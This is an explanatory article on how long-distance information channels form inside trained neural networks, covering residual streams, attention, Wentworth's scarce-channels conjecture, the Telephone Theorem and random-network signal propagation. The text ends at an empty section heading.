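# Long-distance information channels inside trained neural networks: when they form and what selects them

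## What is an information channel inside a neural network, and what makes it long?

An information channel is a route through a neural network by which differences in what one part computes reliably change what another part computes. The two parts may be neighbours, lie many layers apart, or handle words at opposite ends of a long document. Channels matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, because most behaviours depend on several parts, and an explanation has to account for how the output of one affects the next. Long channels are difficult because anything between the two ends can lose, scramble or overwrite the information.

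### Components, weights and training

A neural network is a large function built from many small ones. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes modern image networks as directed graphs without loops, in which the nodes are layers and the edges carry the output of one layer to another. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one entry of that list. A component is any part that an analyst treats as one unit, whether a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head (explained below). Its activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input. They change with every input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

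The designer of a network chooses its topology, meaning which components connect to which, and usually sets the starting weights at random. Training then adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The standard method is gradient descent. Each step works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained their image classifiers for up to 600,000 of these steps, with 256 images per step. Nobody specifies a particular channel during this process, so the channels that form depend on the topology, the starting weights and the training steps.

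### Skip connections, the residual stream and attention heads

In a plain stack of layers, each layer receives only the output of the layer directly below. Information from layer 2 therefore reaches layer 30 only if the 27 layers in between preserve it. A skip connection carries a layer's input x past the layer and adds it to the layer's output F(x), so the next layer receives F(x) + x.

He and colleagues built very deep networks around this link because deep plain networks trained badly. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had just copied their input, but gradient descent did not find that solution. Skip connections largely removed the problem. On the larger ImageNet collection, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images,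 while its counterpart with skip connections misclassified 25.03%. The researchers suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers is hard to train to copy its input. If so, a plain network has to learn to pass information along unchanged, and learning this is difficult.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, relies on skip connections throughout. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds its output to that list, so the list is the sum of the token's initial numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers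 still use heavily, the stream has 768 dimensions, or 768 numbers at each position.

Components "read" the stream by multiplying it by their weights, and "write" to it by adding their results. Some are neurons, which work on each token position separately. The others are attention heads, which move information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) describes the calculation. At every position, a head uses the stream to compute a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then adds the result to the stream at the query's position. GPT-2 small has 144 such heads, and each uses queries, keys and values of only 64 numbers.

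### Writer, reader and the directions they share

The simplest channel joins two neurons in different layers. The earlier neuron has an activation a, which varies with the input, and a fixed list w of 768 numbers, which represents a direction in the stream's 768-dimensional space. It writes by adding a × w to the stream. The later neuron has its own direction r and reads by taking the dot product of r with the stream, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Because the stream is a sum, the earlier neuron contributes exactly a × (r · w) to what the later one reads. This contribution is zero if r and w are at right angles, however large a is, and equals a if they have length one and point the same way.

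A channel has a writer (the component that puts information in), a reader (the component that uses it) and one or more directions that the two share. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares this to radio, with directions in place of frequencies. Elhage and colleagues describe it algebraically, multiplying a writer's output weights by a reader's input weights to get "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however many layers separate them. The algebra omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read, but most of that operation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights.

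When the reader is an attention head, a writer that affects the head's queries or keys changes which tokens the head attends to, while a writer that affects its values changes what information the head moves from those tokens.

### What counts as narrow

The width of a channel is the number of independent directions along which changes in the writer can affect the reader. A channel is narrow when that number is small compared with the number of dimensions available. A head in GPT-2 small passes everything it moves through 64 numbers before writing to the stream, so a direct channel out of a head can use at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Some channels are much narrower than that. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) traced signals between heads several layers apart in GPT-2 small to just one or two dimensions.

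A channel's dimension measures how much of the shared space it occupies, so a channel that is narrow in this sense can still carry detailed information. A single direction carries a number, which might encode a yes or no, or a finely graded quantity.

That space is crowded. A transformer layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They cannot all write in directions at right angles to one another, but a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A narrow channel can therefore coexist with many others with only a little interference, whereas a wide one can interfere with far more of them.

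### Links, potential channels and traffic

The phrase "these two components are connected" can mean three quite different things, and much confusion about channels comes from sliding between them.

A physical link exists between two components if the wiring offers any path from one to the other, whatever the weights. Links are nearly universal in a transformer, so we learn very little from knowing that one exists. The residual stream connects every component to every later layer at the same position, and attention extends these connections to other positions.

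A potential channel exists when the weights also line up, so that the reader is sensitive to the directions the writer uses. An analyst can check this from the weights alone. The alignment has to exceed chance, because even random directions usually overlap slightly. Wang notes that in a stream of 768 dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/768. This corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.036, compared with 1 for identical directions.

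Traffic is the information that passes through a channel on a given input. It depends on the activations, so a potential channel can easily carry none. The writing neuron may be inactive on that input. The reading head may attend to other tokens, since heads recompute their attention on every pass while their weights stay fixed. A third component may also erase the information before the head reads it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear parts of the residual stream by writing the negative of what they find there. Wang's survey of whole transformers is based on weights, and Wang says it "charts potential connectivity, not traffic".

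Evidence that a channel carries information has to come from running the model, preferably while intervening on it. Researchers can change the writing component's output, hold the model's input fixed, and check whether the reading component changes. Merullo and colleagues first found candidate channels in the weights, then edited those weights and replaced activations to see whether the model's behaviour shifted. For very small changes, the natural measure is a derivative, the amount a downstream value moves per unit of change upstream. It usually varies from input to input, so researchers tend to average it over many inputs. Comparing the weights of direct pairs can also miss an influence, because two components whose weights do not line up at all may still affect each other through a third that reads from one and writes to the other.

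### Distance in depth and across positions

Two components can be far apart in depth, with many layers between them, or far apart across the input, because they handle distant pixels or tokens. The distance that matters for a channel is the internal distance, which is the number of components the information must pass through.

Depth and internal distance are the same in a plain stack of layers, but skip connections make them differ. In GPT-2 small, ten layers lie between a head in the first layer and a head in the last. The residual stream carries a message past those layers, so none of them has to process it for it to arrive, as long as they don't overwrite it. This channel is about the longest the model could have by depth, but one of the shortest by internal distance.

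Distance across the input depends even more on the wiring. In an image network made of 3×3 convolutions, each position in a layer receives input only from the three-by-three patch around the same position in the layer below. If the network has no pooling (a step that merges neighbouring positions into a coarser grid) and computes an output at every pixel, information moves sideways by at most one pixel per layer. For such a network, the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* starts with a width of one pixel and adds two for each layer. After 100 layers, an output can therefore depend on a square 201 pixels wide, which includes pixels 100 positions away that could not affect it after 99 layers.

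With 3×3 convolutions, 100 layers is the minimum for information to travel 100 pixels along a row. It has to step outward at every layer, and only one sequence of sideways steps does this, whereas a pixel near the centre has an enormous number of routes to the same output. In networks with equal weights and no nonlinear functions, a pixel's influence therefore falls off with distance roughly as a bell curve, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The curve's standard deviation for n layers of k×k convolutions is √(n(k² − 1)/12). For 100 layers of 3×3 convolutions, that is about 8 pixels, so a pixel 100 pixels away is about 12 standard deviations out. A standard deviation of 100 pixels would take 15,000 layers. Random weights give the same overall shape. Skip connections do not help, since they carry each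 pixel straight up and not sideways, and Luo and colleagues found that they make the effective region smaller.

Suitable weights could avoid the bell curve. A convolution with a single weight of one at its edge and zeros elsewhere shifts the whole image by one pixel, and a hundred of these in a row would carry the distant pixel's value across unchanged, though all hundred layers would need the right weights.

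Attention removes almost all of this kind of distance. One head in one layer can move information from token 5 to token 105 as easily as to token 6. Vaswani and colleagues list the longest path between any two positions as constant for attention, whereas in a recurrent network, which handles tokens one after another, it grows in proportion to the sequence length. They gave this as one reason for the design, arguing that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. In language models, however, a mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones, so token 5 cannot receive information from token 105. If a designer restricts attention to nearby tokens, the number of layers needed to connect two positions again grows with the distance between them.

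Attention links every permitted pair of positions, but training may not turn those links into channels that carry information. The subject began with a conjecture about when it does. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, John Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth (2023), conjectured that a long channel forms only if training optimises each piece along the way to pass the information on. This raises three questions: whether long channels form in practice and are as rare as that requirement would suggest, what selects the ones that form, and whether they carry only what the task requires.

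## Why might long channels be rare and narrow?

Wentworth's argument, published in February 2023, starts from two pictures of how people live. In the first, a nineteenth-century family of twelve shares a 500-square-foot home, where everyone knows what everyone else is doing and privacy takes effort. In the second, a few hundred fur trappers are scattered across half of Montana. None of them knows how the others are doing, and finding out takes a long, expensive journey.

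The family illustrates what Wentworth calls scarce modules. A module is a group of parts that interacts with the rest of a system only through a few limited channels. In a crowded house, people communicate without effort and modules are hard to create. The trappers illustrate scarce channels, since they are isolated by default and have to work to communicate.

Wentworth hypothesizes that neural networks, and brains too, typically start out like the trappers. He calls the post a "mental model and intuitive story" and says he won't particularly defend the hypothesis in it. He is interested in its implications. If long channels form only under pressure, an interpreter who knows what supplies the pressure would know something about what the channels carry before looking inside the network.

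### The argument in four premises

Wentworth does not number his steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. An untrained network discards almost all the information that enters it.
2. The optimisation pressure needed to form a channel grows with the number of parts on the route.
3. Training keeps a channel about as small as the task allows.
4. The pressure to connect two distant places in a network comes only from dependence between the parts of the environment that those places touch.

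Optimisation pressure is how strongly training favours weight settings with a given property over typical settings. If all four premises hold, information travels long distances inside a trained network only if it also travels long distances in the environment.

The other steps depend heavily on the first. If distant parts of a network already exchanged plenty of information before training, a long channel could exist even if nothing had selected it, and we could learn little about the environment from its contents. The first step is also the easiest to doubt. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth that a random network loses no information if all its layers are invertible.

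### What a long channel costs

Wentworth pictures the untrained network as a row of small pieces that don't communicate. To form a channel, training has to adjust every piece on the route, so he expects the "bits of optimization" required to grow roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. Each bit halves the set of possible settings, so if only one random setting in 2^k has some property, finding one that has it takes k bits.

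An illustration with invented numbers makes the growth concrete. Suppose a message must pass through n parts, and a random setting of each part relays it correctly with probability p. The chance that all n parts relay it is pⁿ, so the channel costs

log₂(1/pⁿ) = n log₂(1/p) bits.

With p = 1/8, each part requires 3 bits. A route of 12 parts therefore requires 36 bits, so only about one random setting in 69 billion would contain a working channel. A route of 6 parts requires 18 bits, and about one random setting in 262,000 would contain it. Because the number of bits grows linearly with length, the odds of getting a channel by luck fall exponentially. This supports Wentworth's claim that long channels won't form by accident even if short ones sometimes do.

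The calculation assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently, which can be badly wrong for real networks. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so weights that preserve a message at one step will often preserve it at the next. In the extreme case, where one successful relay guarantees all the others, the whole route requires 3 bits whatever its length. Dependence can also make a channel less likely. Each part receives the message in the form the previous part produces, so a setting that relays well after one neighbour may garble the message after another.

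The formula also depends on what counts as a part. In Wentworth's picture, every part along the line has to help carry the message, as in a plain stack of layers. A residual stream carries a message past most layers without their help. Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment that a transformer can bring any two inputs together by changing two parameters. If he is right, n stays small in a transformer even when the inputs are thousands of tokens apart.

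The number of bits measures how rare a working channel is among random settings, not how long training takes to find one. A random search would need about 69 billion draws, on average, to find a 36-bit channel. Gradient descent instead follows the slope of the loss, so it may find a rare setting quickly if each partial improvement lowers the loss.

### Why training might keep the channel small

Wentworth gives no separate argument for the third premise. He expects optimisation to produce systems that pass along only as much information as they need to meet their objective. The calculation above supplies a reason, at least if each extra piece of information needs its own relays. In that example, one number gets through all 12 parts with probability 2⁻³⁶. Ten numbers, each with an independent chance of 1/8 at each part, all get through with probability 2⁻³⁶⁰. If one number is enough for the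 task, the settings that carry all ten are rarer by a factor of 2³²⁴ and achieve no lower loss, so training would not favour them.

This reasoning only works for the trappers. In the crowded house, extra information reaches everyone anyway, and blocking it takes effort. If a network is like the crowded house, training that stops once the loss is low would leave wide channels in place, because narrowing them would take work and bring no benefit. So the prediction that channels are narrow depends on the first premise as much as the prediction that they are rare.

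The argument also assumes that carrying more information places extra requirements on the network, but a part that copies everything it receives relays ten numbers as easily as one. Wentworth raises a related loophole, that two channels might share parameters so that selecting for one also selects for the other.

He uses "small" to mean that a channel carries little information, not that it uses few dimensions. Finding that two attention heads communicate along one direction is therefore consistent with his prediction but does not confirm it.

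### Where the pressure comes from

The fourth premise concerns the environment, which a network meets at interface points such as pixels, token positions and outputs. Wentworth asks what could make training connect two interface points, and begins with cases where nothing would. If a network's loss doesn't depend on its input, training doesn't favor carrying information from input to output. Similarly, if a network generates images whose pixels are all independent, training doesn't favor carrying information between pixels.

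Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Two unrelated coin flips share 0 bits, while a fair coin flip and an exact copy of it share 1 bit. Wentworth claims that a channel between two interface points requires some mutual information between the corresponding parts of the environment, and that training presumably selects the channel to carry that information or some function of it.

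Imagine a collection of photographs, half taken by day and half at night. A pixel in the top left corner is bright by day and dark by night in 90% of the pictures. The same is true of a pixel in the bottom right corner, and its exceptions are independent of the first pixel's. The two pixels then match in 82% of the pictures and share about 0.32 bits of information. Someone who already knows whether it is day or night learns nothing more about one pixel from the other. A network that has to predict the second pixel from the first can therefore improve its prediction only by carrying evidence about the time of day across the image.

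The premise is about routes between interface points. The argument covers a signal between two attention heads deep inside a network only as part of such a route.

In the photographs, one simple fact about the scene accounts for everything that the distant pixels share. Wentworth needs something like this to hold widely, so he draws on his earlier work on natural abstractions, which are compact summaries of a complicated system that keep the information relevant far away and that many different minds and machines would come to use. Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse tracks the cat's position and direction because their effects are stable, while the effects of each hair's movement are too small and too quickly lost in noise for the mouse to use.

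### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main mathematical support for this picture is his Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. His *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021) traces the idea to chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they ruin long-range predictions about almost everything except conserved quantities, such as the total energy of an isolated gas. He wanted a similar result for systems with randomness.

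The theorem concerns a chain of variables M0, M1, M2 and so on, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the variable directly before it. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. In the game, M0 is the original message, and the fifth player has only the fourth player's version to go on. A player can't recover what the previous player's version has already lost, so information about M0 never rises along the chain:

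I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ … ≥ 0,

where I(M0; Mn) is the mutual information between M0 and Mn. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero has to level off. Far enough along, each step loses almost nothing, and what survives in the limit is information carried by quantities that are conserved from one step to the next.

Suppose M0 consists of two fair coin flips. Every player reports the first flip correctly but misreports the second 10% of the time. The message starts with 2 bits. The first player's report contains about 1.53 bits about M0, the fifth player's about 1.08, and the tenth player's about 1.01. The total approaches 1 bit, all of it about the first flip.

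Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, worked out exactly what it means for a step to lose nothing. He assumes variables with finitely many values. The information about M0 is the same at steps n and n + 1 if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ that meet two conditions. Their values agree with probability 1:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

And each value is as good as the full variable for predicting M0:

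P(M0 | Mₙ) = P(M0 | fₙ(Mₙ)), and likewise for n + 1.

If the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M0, then Mₙ adds nothing about M0 once Mₙ₊₁ is known. Because of the order of the chain, Mₙ₊₁ also adds nothing once Mₙ is known. The two variables must therefore give the same probabilities for M0. These probabilities are the conserved quantity, so fₙ can be the function that maps each value of Mₙ to them. Conversely, if such matching functions exist, both variables give the same probabilities for M0, and the step has lost nothing.

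Lang later marked this version as obsolete in favour of the one in *Natural Abstractions*, for which Chan wrote the formal proof. The replacement also covers continuous variables and chains that keep losing a little information at every step. There the values fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability, so the chance that they differ noticeably from a final limit shrinks towards zero.

Wentworth applies the theorem to the world by treating the space between two distant things as the line of players. Physical influence is local, so information about one object has to pass through everything in between to reach the other, and noise or chaos destroys most of it on the way. Jenner and his co-authors use a rotating gear to show what survives. The speed of the whole gear can be worked out from any small patch of the metal, but the velocity of a single atom can't be worked out from a patch far away. If distant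 interface points share only robust summaries like the gear's speed, and training builds a channel only to carry what they share, then the channel carries only such summaries. The theorem supports the part of this argument about the environment, but the part about the network has to rest on the scarcity of channels.

### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem does not support the claim that long channels are narrow, as Lang, Jenner and Chan point out in an appendix to their post, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. A chain that copies M0 perfectly at every step satisfies the theorem, and its "summary" is as large as M0 itself. The theorem also does not guarantee that the conserved quantity is a concept a person could recognise, because in general it is just a list of probabilities for M0. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system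 interact through a fairly low-dimensional summary. His critics also believe that the world has such summaries, but think this claim about our universe needs its own evidence. Wentworth later agreed that he had put the claim too strongly.

They also object to his slogan that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", because information can survive forever even when no quantity is exactly the same at any two steps. In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each new piece, and continues. Every cut adds a random error with standard deviation σ. The average length changes a little with every generation, but the errors increasingly cancel as the number of pieces doubles. After n generations, the average estimates the original length with a standard error of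 σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. Wentworth discussed this exception when he introduced the theorem, but the critics complain that his summaries leave it out and that readers come away believing that only exact constraints matter.

A more serious problem with applying the theorem to neural networks is that it describes an infinite limit. Most useful abstractions matter only at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases any trace of it before it reaches another galaxy. Two pixels in a photograph or two tokens in a document are a finite distance apart, so they may share details that would vanish over a longer chain. Training can select a channel that carries those details as readily as one that carries a broad summary.

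Jenner, Lang and Chan raise two further problems that affect how much an interpreter could learn from the argument. One is that the amount of shared information depends on how we divide a system into variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of some origin, their positions share information, but this shared information can disappear if we describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Pixels and tokens settle this choice at the edge of a network, but not in its interior.

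The other problem is that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Each scrambled message corresponds to exactly one original, so the two have full mutual information. So even if the information inside a network perfectly matched the information outside it, the two might not look alike.

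A later paper, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), partly removes the reliance on infinite limits by defining a summary for two finite collections of data and measuring every approximation in bits. Its example is two batches of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Once we know the bias, the first batch gives us almost no further information about the second. We can also estimate the bias accurately from either batch alone. Any two quantities with both properties must contain approximately the same information.

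The central step of the proof can be read as a fact about channels. If a variable accounts for all the dependence between two collections of data, it must determine any quantity that we can work out from each collection alone. The post compares this variable to a pipe, since whatever appears at both ends must have gone through it. These results hold for finite data and tolerate small errors, but they apply only where such a quantity exists, and they don't limit its size. The quantity is small for a die, which has one bias per face to estimate, but it could be large for a page of text, because the first and last paragraphs may share many facts.

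### How far the conclusion reaches

Wentworth concludes that a summary that travels far inside the network should match one that travels far outside it, but he notes that the environment may also contain abstractions that never appear in the network. For example, the season may not help a network tell cats from dogs in photographs, even if it affects the light in every corner of the picture. Failing to find a particular abstraction inside a network is therefore not evidence against the argument, but finding a long channel whose contents correspond to no distant dependence in the training data would be.

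The argument also doesn't apply to short distances. Neighbouring parts may exchange information that doesn't correspond to anything long-range in the environment, because a short channel takes so little to form that it can arise by luck or as a side effect of something else.

A commenter, MadHatter, suspected that transformers start out crowded and asked Wentworth how that would affect the argument. Wentworth answered that it would then take many bits of selection to produce a reusable part, one that does the same job in many different settings. The environment could supply those bits only if something similar happened repeatedly in different contexts. That might explain why trained networks contain reusable parts, but not what their long channels carry, because distant parts of a crowded network exchange information whether or not the environment selects for it.

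## Does an untrained network already pass information over long distances?

Wentworth's first premise is that an untrained network discards almost all the information that enters it. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Jenner described a simple network for which this is false. Each layer multiplies its input by a random square matrix, then applies an invertible nonlinear function to every entry. A random square matrix has an inverse with probability one, so anyone who knows the weights can undo the layers one by one and recover the input exactly. The output therefore retains all the information in the input.

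Jenner conceded that real networks often have hidden layers smaller than their input, which limits how much information gets through. But a small layer limits a trained network just as much, so the cause would be the layer's width, not its random weights. Some common nonlinear functions aren't invertible either, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Jenner thought it would be very strange if the choice between ReLU and an invertible function such as tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1, determined whether a network's internals mirror the outside world.

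His own explanation was that a random network does pass information along, but not in an easily usable form. Wentworth replied that this was probably right, at least on the simplest view of a network. He suggested that mutual information might still work if we treat the weights as unknown, but might be too hard to compute.

### Where mutual information breaks down

Mutual information is a problematic measure here because a network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If a million different photographs all produce different activations in some layer, those activations identify the photograph. The mutual information is then about 20 bits, which is what it takes to pick one item out of a million. As long as the activations stay distinct, this figure is the same at layer 2 and layer 200, and before and after training. For inputs that vary continuously,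 the mutual information is usually infinite, because the activations determine the input to every decimal place, and the millionth place counts as much as the first.

A little noise restores a sensible answer. Suppose a component reads a normally distributed signal with a variance of 1, mixed with noise that has a variance of 0.01. It receives

½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 3.3 bits.

If the layers in between shrink the signal's variance to 0.005 and the noise stays the same, the component receives only about 0.3 bits. Without noise, the shrinking would lose no information, because multiplying by a large enough number would reverse it. The size of the surviving signal therefore matters for any component that reads it with limited precision.

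The answer changes again if the weights are treated as unknown, as Wentworth suggests. Suppose a layer's weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each output is then a weighted sum whose distribution depends only on the length of the input x. Someone who sees the outputs but not the weights can learn the length of x but nothing about its direction. If two inputs pass through the same unknown weights, the outputs also carry evidence about the angle between the inputs. This is a reasonable model of an untrained network, because each component's weights are independent of the others', so no component is adapted to how earlier ones have scrambled the input. It is a poor model of a trained network, because training adjusts the components together.

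### Usable information

Jenner pointed to a different measure, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). The paper opens with the example of an intercepted message in code. Like the output of a one-way permutation, the message contains information that its reader can't extract.

Their definition therefore begins with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every possible value y of the thing to be predicted. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves:

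H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Usable information is the improvement that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

The set V must also let the reader ignore X and make any prediction it could have made without it, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it reduces to the amount of variance explained by a linear regression.

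For example, suppose you flip two fair coins, and let Y be 1 if the flips disagree and 0 if they agree. An unrestricted reader who sees both flips has 1 bit of information about Y, but a reader who can only add up weighted evidence from each flip has 0 bits, because neither flip is evidence about Y by itself. If an earlier component compares the flips and passes on the result, the restricted reader also has 1 bit.

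In this example, processing increases the usable information, whereas it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a deep network is meant to turn pixels into features from which a simple reader can predict the label. But it is a problem for Wentworth, because the Telephone Theorem depends on the rule that information cannot increase along a chain. If he uses usable information to defend his claim about untrained networks, he also needs a new argument in those terms for his claim about the environment. Otherwise, he will be comparing two different quantities. Jenner had no strong opinion about how much would change, but he was hesitant to trust arguments based on mutual information if we want a different measure.

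Usable information also depends on the choice of V. For a component inside a network, the natural choice is the set of functions that component can compute with one set of weights and one nonlinear function. The component is therefore much less able to extract information than an analyst who knows every weight in the model.

### Order and chaos in random networks

A well-developed theory describes how random layers change the lengths of their inputs and the angles between them, which are the only properties of the inputs that can be recovered without knowing the weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) analysed plain stacks of wide layers. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the layer, and each bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its sum)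 from a normal distribution with variance σ_b². In a wide layer the random contributions average out, so σ_w² and σ_b² almost completely determine how lengths and angles change.

In the untrained tanh networks tested, an input's length often settled to a fixed value within 4 layers, whatever its starting value. The correlation between two inputs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, took about 20 layers to settle. The biases make the two inputs more alike because they are the same for both, while large weights combined with the nonlinear function make them less alike.

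The balance depends on the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small difference between inputs. The theory calls this factor χ:

χ = σ_w² × the average of φ′(√q z)²,

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, q is the settled value of the inputs' squared length per neuron, and z is a standard normal variable. The weights multiply the squared difference by σ_w² on average, and the slopes, which for tanh are at most 1, then reduce it.

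If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and differences between inputs shrink at every layer until all inputs look the same. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and small differences grow until every pair of inputs has the same correlation, somewhere below 1. Two nearly identical photographs then become as different from each other as two unrelated ones. A critical line, where χ is exactly 1, divides the two phases.

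A chaotic network may keep all the mutual information between its input and output, since different inputs still produce different outputs. But a component that reads the output can't rely on similar inputs producing similar outputs, so learning from one photograph of a cat helps it little with the next. Jenner's distinction between present and usable information matters most in this phase.

### How deep a difference travels

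Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a distance. In the ordered phase, let d₀ be the squared size of a small difference between two inputs. Each layer multiplies it by χ, so after l layers

d_l = χˡ d₀ = e^(l ln χ) d₀.

Writing this as e^(−l/ξ) d₀ gives

ξ = −1/ln χ.

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the squared difference falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. After 50 layers, about 0.5% of the squared difference remains, so the difference itself is about 7% of its original size. For χ = 0.99, ξ is about 99 layers, and 61% of the squared difference remains after 50 layers. As χ approaches 1, ξ grows without limit. In the chaotic phase, a similar formula gives the depth over which pairs of inputs lose their original correlations.

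So the first premise holds for some random networks and fails for others, depending on how large the designer makes their initial weights. The designer can't choose this size freely, because it also determines whether training works. In a network of constant width, the squared size of the gradient is multiplied by the same factor χ at each layer going back from the output. The gradient therefore vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase.

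Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain networks of 10 to 300 layers on the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a range of initial weight sizes. The networks learned to fit their training data only when they were no deeper than about six times ξ. This limit barely depended on the images, the length of training or the optimisation method. When χ = 0.9, the limit is about 57 layers, and a squared difference shrinks to about 1/400 of its original size over that depth. The researchers did not know why the multiple was six.

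This complicates Wentworth's argument, because gradient descent struggles to train a plain network that fits his first premise well over its full depth. A successful plain network therefore probably didn't start out that way. Useful channels could still be scarce, since a random network near the critical line preserves differences in general and is not tuned to deliver any particular fact to any particular component. But a difference made at one end of such a network reaches the other end before training begins, and the trappers in Wentworth's story have no equivalent of that.

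The derivation covers fully connected networks with bounded nonlinear functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. The critical point also disappears under dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some neurons. Dropping just 1% of them is enough, because dropout switches off different neurons for two copies of the same input, and the copies drift apart. In the experiments, this limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, however carefully the researchers chose the weights.

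### What skip connections change

Skip connections carry the original signal forward by addition, so it avoids repeated multiplication by random matrices. Suppose each block in a residual network adds a vector as long as the initial one and at right angles to everything already in the sum. After 100 blocks, the initial vector accounts for 1/101 of the squared length, or about 1%. After 200 blocks, it accounts for about 0.5%. In a plain stack with χ = 0.9, about 0.003% of a squared difference survives 100 layers, and less than a billionth survives 200. The initial vector in the residual network also keeps its original directions, so a component that reads along them can pick it up without undoing earlier transformations.

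*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) shows that in random tanh networks without skip connections, the angle between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially fast with depth. Adding skip connections makes this approach much slower, so that it follows a power of the depth. The network still eventually loses the geometry of its inputs, but it is far from doing so at the depths people normally use. Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering near the edge of chaos for many layers. They also found that gradients in these networks typically can't vanish, although they can still grow.

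Their model leaves out convolutions and batch normalisation, a rescaling step in the image networks that made skip connections popular, so the exact rates may not carry over. The basic effect of adding the input back doesn't depend on those details, so Wentworth's first premise looks wrong about distance across layers in any architecture with a residual stream.

### Attention and rank collapse

Only attention carries information between token positions. An untrained head usually has small random queries and keys, so it attends almost equally to every available position. If there are 1,024 unrelated tokens, each contributes about a thousandth of the squared length of the head's output. A distant token affects every later position, but its contribution is tiny and mixed in with all the others.

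Stacking such layers makes the problem worse. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that in networks built from attention alone, with no skip connections and no neurons between the attention layers, the lists of numbers at different positions become identical extremely quickly as layers are added. This effect is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

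Let r be the size of what is left after subtracting the best common vector from every position. For a network with one head per layer, the proof shows that a layer turns r into at most c × r³, where the constant c depends on the size of the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The fall accelerates because a head computes its attention patterns from the vectors at each position. As the vectors become more alike, the patterns do too, so each layer averages the vectors more thoroughly.

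The proof guarantees collapse only if the weights are small enough, but in the experiments collapse also occurred well outside that condition. Dong and colleagues then restored the missing parts one at a time. Layers of neurons slowed the collapse, and layer normalisation made no difference. Skip connections were crucial because they let each position keep its own content. However, the proof shows only that a network with skip connections can avoid collapse, not that it does so for every setting of the weights.

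In a collapsed network, every position holds the same blend of the whole text. Information has therefore travelled as far as it can, but there is no longer any way to tell which position it came from. Wentworth's two pictures don't distinguish between information reaching a position and its source being identifiable there. As in the crowded house, every position receives something from everywhere, but almost none of it can be recovered.

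### Where the theory of transformers stands

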